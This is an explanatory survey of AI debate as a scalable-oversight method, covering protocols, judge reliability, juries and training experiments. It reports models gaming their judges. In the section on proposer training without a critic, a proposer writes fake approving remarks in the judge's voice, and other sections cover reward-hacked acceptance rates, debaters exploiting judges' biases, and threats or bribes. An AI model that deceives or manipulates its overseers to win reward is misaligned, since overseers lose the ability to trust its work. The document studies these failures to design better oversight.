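1. Alice splits the current claim into smaller ones and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers don't imply the claim.
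2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob chooses a smaller claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues with that claim.

At the lowest level, the judge checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if she answered it correctly, and Bob wins if she didn't.

#### Checking 99 papers

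Suppose a claim holds only if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false report is at least 17/66, or about one in four.

Now suppose that each report about a paper rests on 99 smaller claims in the same way, and each of those on another 99. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at its lowest level. The chance of success is at least one in four at each of the three levels, so a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. With 191 independent debates, the chance that at least one catches it is at least 95%, and the judge checks only 191 claims.

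If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the claim. Bob would have a 2% chance of finding that error, so the rules let him object to how she broke up the claim. The table shows how the figures change with the number of papers Alice reports as supportive, assuming the same numbers at all three levels.

| Papers said to support the claim | False reports needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of finding one, one level | Minimum chance, three levels |
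|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% | 1 in 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 1 in 8 |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers. If exactly 60 support the claim, she loses even though she is right, unless she can find a less fragile argument for it.

The designer has to limit the number of levels in a debate as well as the sensitivity at each level. If Alice repeatedly splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into two ranges, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, so her obfuscated argument would pass every sensitivity check. But after a thousand splits, the chance of catching her is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

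#### Measuring sensitivity

Bob calculates the *fractional block sensitivity*, which measures how thinly someone could spread errors that overturn the conclusion. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supportive reports form a sensitive block. The fractional block sensitivity is at least 4 if a sensitive block can be chosen at random so that each answer has at most a one-in-four chance of being included.

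This is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear limits. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w(B):

maximise Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1

Every such problem has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t(i) to each answer instead:

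minimise Σ t(i), where every t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the weights of its answers add up to at least 1

For the 99 papers, the best solution gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 supportive reports and 0 to the rest. Any 17 supportive reports then have a total weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob chooses each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

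Checking every answer with equal probability isn't always best. Suppose the claim also requires a certain dataset to be authentic. A single error about the dataset would overturn the conclusion, so the answer about the dataset gets a weight of 1, while each supportive report still gets 1/17. The sensitivity rises to 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob checks the dataset with a probability of 17/83 and each supportive paper with a probability of 1/83. He has at least a 20% chance of finding an error whether Alice lied about the dataset or about 17 papers.

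#### Why no protocol can do much better

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ over d levels, a checker must examine at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of the lowest-level claims to be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, whatever the truth. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58 claims.

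To prove this, the researchers treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that can see the whole tree. They start with a true conclusion and record how often the checker examines each claim. If the checker makes too few checks, changing only claims it rarely examines could make the conclusion false. The checker would then usually see the same evidence whether the conclusion was true or false.

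The bound includes Bob's checks as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but Bob might have to check all 970,299 claims to find the error.

The result assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn how a person would judge a claim only by asking about that claim. It also assumes that all the lowest-level claims are different. If human verdicts followed a known pattern, a checker might be able to infer many of them from a few. Some powerful results in complexity theory depend on seeing the program that produces the verdicts, but nobody can inspect human judgement in that way. The researchers suggest that relaxing the assumption in other ways, or using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, might lead to better protocols.

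All these figures assume the judge is always right. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 debates, so the designer would have to compare how often she loses instead of treating a single loss as proof of dishonesty. An honest Alice would lose 1% of debates, while a dishonest one caught at the minimum rate would lose about 2.5%.

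### Why a dominant strategy is a better target for training

In prover-estimator debate, honesty is the result of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover, Alice, commits to a strategy first and the estimator, Bob, responds. For each dishonest strategy Alice could use, Bob has a response that keeps her from gaining by it, but the response depends on her strategy, so he may have to learn new estimates whenever training changes her. Until he does, her dishonest answers may earn more reward than honest ones, and training will reinforce them. A developer would therefore need to train Bob close to his best response between Alice's updates. If both learn at similar speeds, their strategies may cycle, as in matching pennies.

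In the sensitivity-based protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, provided that the honest argument meets the sensitivity limit and the debate is repeated enough times to make catching a lie very likely. Honesty is Alice's best strategy whether she faces a weak Bob, a strong Bob or an old copy, so training can push her in the same direction against all of them. Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's habits. When the rule for combining answers is as simple as a majority vote, a short program could play his part without any training.

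The newer protocol also guarantees that every wrong answer has at least the same minimum chance of being exposed. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to do well on average, so Alice might still give wrong answers to a small share of questions.

A dominant strategy can still provide a weak training signal. In the 1/64 example, a dishonest Alice might win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one would win them all, so training would have to detect a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A learning algorithm might also fail to find the honest strategy in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that dominant strategies are much easier to train for, but it reports no training experiments.

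### An attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Their main experiment used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, as the prover (Alice) and the estimator (Bob). The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Larger language models judged the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

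Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs remained very close to those of the original model. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models showed similar problems. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the smaller claims had little connection to the larger ones, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

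Guan and Hou conclude that the players fell into degenerate strategies because gradient-based training can't learn from the protocol's incentives as they stand. They argue that small models are not the only reason. But the prover barely changed in response to the incentives, so the experiment can't show where they would lead. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, or about 20 times. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, and Guan and Hou list model size and computing power as limitations.

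Their setup also departed from the theory. They trained the estimator to match the larger models' labels for the smaller claims, instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's payoff, so the game was not zero-sum. This also gave the estimator supervision on intermediate claims, which the protocol is supposed to make unnecessary. They updated the estimator only once per iteration, which may have left it far from its best response. The theorem also requires stable decompositions in which the smaller claims settle the larger one, but nothing in the training ensured this.

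The debates were shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment did not test resistance to obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou propose first making the judge's labels reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would also restrict the prover to a few forms of claim, such as a quotation from the passage, before training both players together. They would test deep arguments with hidden errors only if that joint training were stable.

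## Choosing who judges and what the judge can see

Guan and Hou's first recommendation was to make the judge's labels reliable, which every protocol described so far requires. The designer decides whether the judge is a person or a model, how capable it is, whether it can read the material under dispute, and whether it decides alone. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from experiments without training, in which researchers prompt models to argue for different answers to a question and count how often the judge picks the correct one.

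### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate might have done just as well with a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared debate with consultancy, as have most later studies. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, but nobody argues back. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. This setup imitates ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates an answer after hearing only from the model that wrote it.

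Because consultants are split evenly between right and wrong answers, a judge that believes both groups equally often will score exactly 50%, however trusting it is. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%. If a more persuasive consultant raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, accuracy falls to 57.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

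If the same persuasive consultant defended the truth nine times out of ten, the judge would score 87.5%. Accuracy under consultancy therefore depends partly on how often the experimenters make the consultant lie, and debate can beat consultancy without beating a judge who answers alone. Some studies also compare debate with a judge answering alone. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead propose measuring how much a procedure favours truth-telling over deception.

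*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* updates the 2018 experiment with images. Against a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's own guesses from random parts of the image. When the judge also trained, debate and consultancy were about equally effective.

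### A text that only the debaters can read

Debate had its clearest early successes when the debaters could read something the judge could not. Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a source text hidden from the judges, who were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then had language models argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debate again helped, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges outperformed model judges in every version of this experiment.

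Those human judges still chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 cases. In debates, this was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. In consultancies, it was usually because the judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant. A consultant who shows no contrary evidence may be honest and have none to show, or may be hiding it. An opponent who has read the same story can settle this by quoting the missing passage.

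Results were less consistent without a hidden text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not reliably beat the judge answering alone. They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them, although the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw. In six of the other 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

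So a critic has to know something the judge doesn't, and the judge has to understand it when told. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) turns the first condition into a test that a designer can run beforehand.

#### When a few checks do harm

An informal experiment with 106 questions about invented worlds suggests that letting the judge look up a few facts can backfire. The debaters, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, could read a page describing each world. The judge could only ask another model whether the page supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

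| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The smaller judge mostly went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, then trusting that side more. The larger judge more often checked an honest statement and got a misleading "no". In one case, it asked whether a government had paid a fine without dispute. The page reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute. The checking model answered "no" when it should have answered that the page didn't cover the point.

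A better checking model would remove some of these errors, and the result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. But the smaller judge's mistakes still show why it matters who chooses what to check. In the decomposition protocols, the critic directs the judge to a claim the answer depends on, but these judges had to find such a claim themselves.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often already have a belief about the answer to a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges assessed factual claims after talking to either one AI adviser (consultancy) or two opposing ones (debate). Debate outperformed consultancy by 10% overall. Accuracy improved by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics, even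 though the sceptics had more to correct.

Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. Consultants often reinforced a judge's opinion when they shared it and met resistance when they disagreed. Rahman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between judges' final verdicts and the facts under debate, compared with 0.20 under consultancy. Model judges told to adopt human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for model judges without personas.

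In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Each pair follows from a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The policy actually restricted an existing market. About half the human judges in each condition started with the wrong broader belief.

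Each judge picked a statement and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, so their only advantage was being more knowledgeable or more capable than the judge.

#### Human judges

The table covers 507 human judgments in five conditions, plus two voting rules that the researchers applied to the same data afterwards. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if there were no real effect. By convention, values below .05 count as statistically significant.

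| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
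| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

Debate helped people and consultancy did not, but one debate group's gain of 16.3 percentage points probably overstates the benefit. That group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only about nine points above it. Some of its early answers must have been unlucky guesses, which tend to improve when people answer again. The three other groups that read debates started near 50% and gained between 4 and 11 points.

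#### Model judges

Models judged the same debates with mixed results. These figures are for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
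| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline is not statistically significant, although its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, failed most clearly, ending with accuracy close to chance.

The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from the debate, and the dishonest side had many correct answers to overturn. Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold the true broader belief and others to hold the false one. Across both groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but GPT-5.2 judges with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These judges may have been following their instructions instead of weighing the arguments, since the prompt asked them to adopt a belief but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

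Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to benefit, and small open models may be too weak to follow them. The human results don't fit this pattern easily, because people presumably knew the least about these subjects and still improved.

### Persuasion that works for either side

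The debaters in those experiments argued for a side but were not told to manipulate the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added such instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a device that exploits a known bias: an early framing that affects how the judge interprets later evidence, a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. The device supported the true accusation in some debates and the false one in others.

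Across 369 human judges, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. The result therefore shows that people are vulnerable to such devices, but not how often debaters would use them unprompted. Training would select in a similar way, however, because it reinforces whatever sways the judge.

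Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Noticing manipulation may protect judges, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have looked for bias on the side they had just rejected. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence.

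Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, though, so this compares two stories with two others, and some may have been harder. Together, the two figures imply that the judges did little better than guessing.

#### AI against expert persuaders

Language models can also be more persuasive than elite human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions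 by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among the better informed). This matters for scalable oversight because judges will often know less than the systems they supervise.

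The experiment had one persuader and no opponent, so it resembles consultancy more than debate. It strengthens the case against letting a human judge hear from only one capable model. It also suggests that a human critic would be less persuasive than an AI proposer, whereas two copies of one model should be about equally persuasive. But the study measured how much opinions on policy changed, not whether people moved toward a correct answer. Persuasive skill also helps the honest debater, and in Khan and colleagues' debates the honest side gained more from it.

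Debaters might also influence a judge without arguing about the question. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, and note that the debater doesn't have to be able to carry them out as long as the judge believes it can.

### Errors that debaters can steer toward

A judge's random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with, because a designer can ask the judge several times and take the most common answer. But a systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of claim comes up. Many theoretical results on debate leave no room for such errors because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, they let human judgement define the correct answer. That paper instead treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes, so its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

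A judge's average error rate can understate the risk of a wrong decision, because the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of small claims wrong, and those claims are scattered at random. If a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward any of 100 claims, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. With 300 claims to choose from, the chance is 95%.

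*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate a human judge's systematic errors when nobody knows which questions they affect. The designer assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a statement. The other, Bob, tries to refute it and may alter a limited share of the judge's answers.

Suppose a claim holds if a majority of 100 smaller claims are true, and the judge errs on at most five of them. Bob may reverse five of the judge's verdicts, and Alice wins if she still has a majority. If the main claim is false, at most 50 of the smaller ones are true, so the judge accepts at most 55 and Bob can deny Alice her majority. If the judge accepts 58, Alice still has 53 after Bob's changes and wins. The drawback of this safety margin is that a true claim with only 53 true parts loses even when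 the judge makes no mistakes. The margin is much like the requirement in decomposition protocols that arguments be stable.

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how a designer would choose ε. Experiments on human judges offer little help so far. Carro and colleagues' judges were wrong 42% of the time after a debate, but they were judging whole questions. People may do much better on the small claims at the end of a well-designed protocol. Researchers would need to measure how often people misjudge those claims, including the ones a hostile debater would pick.

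### Juries

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, according to Carro and colleagues, that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach and not only on average. The paper proposes juries with diverse members, because an argument that fools one member may not fool the others.

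The mathematical case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. According to *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, his argument assumes that members judge independently and that each is right at least half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three members and 71% with seven. If each is right 40% of the time, adding members makes the majority vote less accurate.

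Shared biases violate the first condition. In the invented example below, a debater exploits a bias that all the judges share in one of every five debates. Each judge is right 20% of the time in those debates and 70% of the time in the rest, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent.

| Number of judges | Ordinary debates | Debates that exploit the bias | All debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 60% |
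| 3 | 78% | 10% | 65% |
| 7 | 87% | 3% | 71% |

Overall accuracy is almost the same as with fully independent judges, so the largest panel would score best in a test on mixed debates. But a dishonest debater who learned to exploit the bias would beat that panel 97% of the time.

Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, panels that voted were the most accurate, but most of the improvement over the 45.8% baseline came from the debate. Individual judges in the same pool of data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote raised this to 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

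Panels of models gained even less. Carro and colleagues gave the members opposing beliefs, with one side in the majority by a single judge, so that accuracy would start near 50%. With a majority vote, the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant gain, and seven copies did not do significantly better. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority often switched to the wrong answer during discussion. In panels of identical models, minority judges who were right gave in more often than minority judges who were wrong.

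Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006) for panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Those judges also had different personas, so the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity mattered.

*SLMJury* (2026) found similar limits in a test of small models judging whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-member juries was right 89.61% of the time. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the computation. The strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

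### What speaks for each kind of judge

Human judges have gained more consistently from debate than weaker models have, whether or not a text was hidden from the judge, but they are slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues paid each person $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes with one main debate. Kenton and colleagues trained with a contest that samples eight verdicts on every solution. If each verdict took a session like Liu's, judging 100,000 solutions would cost $3.6 million and take 200,000 hours of people's time. Training a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues originally suggested, would avoid most of this cost, but the model would also learn people's systematic errors.

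A model judge can handle that volume, and a developer can test it on thousands of questions with known answers before relying on it. The test should also measure the judge's accuracy without a debate, because some models do better alone, and it should include dishonest debaters that try to exploit that particular judge. Extra turns may compensate for some weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, in training, an added rebuttal helped a weaker judge more than a stronger one.

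A panel of judges is worth using when its members make different mistakes, which a developer can measure by counting how often they are wrong about the same test questions. Mixing people and models could provide this variety, but in Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed a debate with two models improved only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

Designers can also use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. The *Cognitive Science* agenda, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether weighting training signals by confidence would improve alignment. Debaters whose rewards depended on confident verdicts would have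 a reason to make judges overconfident, which the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment did not have.

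## Turn order, length limits and payoffs in debate training

Most of the experiments on judges used debaters that were prompted but not trained on the verdicts. Training reinforces whatever wins a debate, which may be a good counterargument or a demand in capital letters. The rules help determine which of these the debaters learn.

### Early training with simultaneous speeches

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read a short story and the judge could not. One debater had to defend the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other a tempting wrong one. They gave their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then replied at the same time, so neither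 had the last word.

The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. At each of a debater's turns, the training program sampled two speeches for the same side, continued the debate from each, and compared the judge's final confidence in that side. Training then made the more successful speech more likely. A model trained with the logarithm of the judge's confidence as the payoff won 41% of its debates against the model trained on the confidence itself, and a model trained with the logarithm of the odds won 42%.

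The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model they started from. Consultants, which trained without an opponent, became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they did before training, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates followed almost the same pattern with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit quirks of one judge.

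The debaters' replies to each other did little to improve the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side were as informative as debates with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers together.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so their experiment could not show whether training leads a model to choose better answers.

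### How DeepMind trained a proposer and a critic

In the contest that Kenton and colleagues designed at Google DeepMind, the proposer chooses its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

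They compared debate with two procedures that have no critic. In judge-only training, the judge sees only the proposer's solution. In training on true answers, the payoff is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This second procedure shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

One model had to learn several turns of a debate at the same time, so each training example worked as follows:

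1. The program picks one turn at random, such as the critique.
2. The model writes the earlier turns once.
3. At the chosen turn, the model writes several alternative responses.
4. The program continues the debate from each response until the judge gives its verdicts.
5. Training makes the responses with higher payoffs more likely and leaves the earlier turns alone.

This compares several critiques of the same solution, so a critic doesn't get credit just because the proposer happened to make a mistake.

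| Training | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% is a rough figure because it depends on a difference of two percentage points and on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues ran judge-only training three times and debate four times, and they estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

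After peaking, accuracy fell under judge-only training but stayed near its peak under debate. This difference matters more in practice than the peaks do, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training. Comparing peaks therefore gives judge-only training an advantage it wouldn't have in real use.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. The proposer also shared each batch with the critic. Matches between earlier and later versions suggest that the critic stopped improving after about 25% of the run and the proposer after about 40%. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycling seen in other forms of self-play.

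### What the proposer learned without a critic

Under judge-only training, the proposer learned to insert comments saying that its solution was correct, written as if by the judge or by a critic who wasn't there. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also relied on unjustified shortcuts, wrote with great authority and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

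In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the typing left after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The proposer also wrote a long series of imagined remarks in which the critic and the judge approved its reasoning, and the judge accepted the answer.

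*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3 models that trained, with their reasoning suppressed, against a judge model's verdicts on school mathematics problems. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families made many of the same mistakes, and a strict panel from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers produced by training. Neither using a stronger judge nor training against the panel fixed the problem.

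### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising payoff can mean that the proposer is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

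The table shows three invented judges, each ruling on 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average payoff | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60 | 10 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 68 | 27 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |
| Fooled by the critic | 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 38% | 0.11 |

The second judge's accuracy of 71% is barely above the 70% that a judge would score by accepting every answer. Its MCC shows that it has almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it is useful for detecting judge hacking by either player.

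In DeepMind's experiment, the MCC fell steadily under judge-only training and stayed stable for much longer under debate. With debate, the proposer no longer impersonated the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept checking solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate had this effect. They suspect that a reliable judge lets the proposer keep learning mathematics longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward.

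### Limiting the length of critiques

In the early runs without a word limit, the proposer's accuracy collapsed, and the critic won almost every problem because its messages grew much longer and the judge tended to trust longer criticism. Kenton and colleagues explain that the critic also had the advantage of replying to a finished solution, while the proposer had to write one that would survive any objection.

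The researchers then imposed limits of 50 to 150 words, and the penalty for exceeding them grew with the number of extra words. The limits did not cover private reasoning, so the critic could still search for faults at length before writing.

Under these limits, the critic learned two main tactics. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Complaints about wording sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

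A short critique can expose a serious error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to find the minimum value of an expression. It calculated a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that, at that bound, an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution. The judge confirmed this and ruled against the proposer.

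Accuracy was similar across the word limits tested. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

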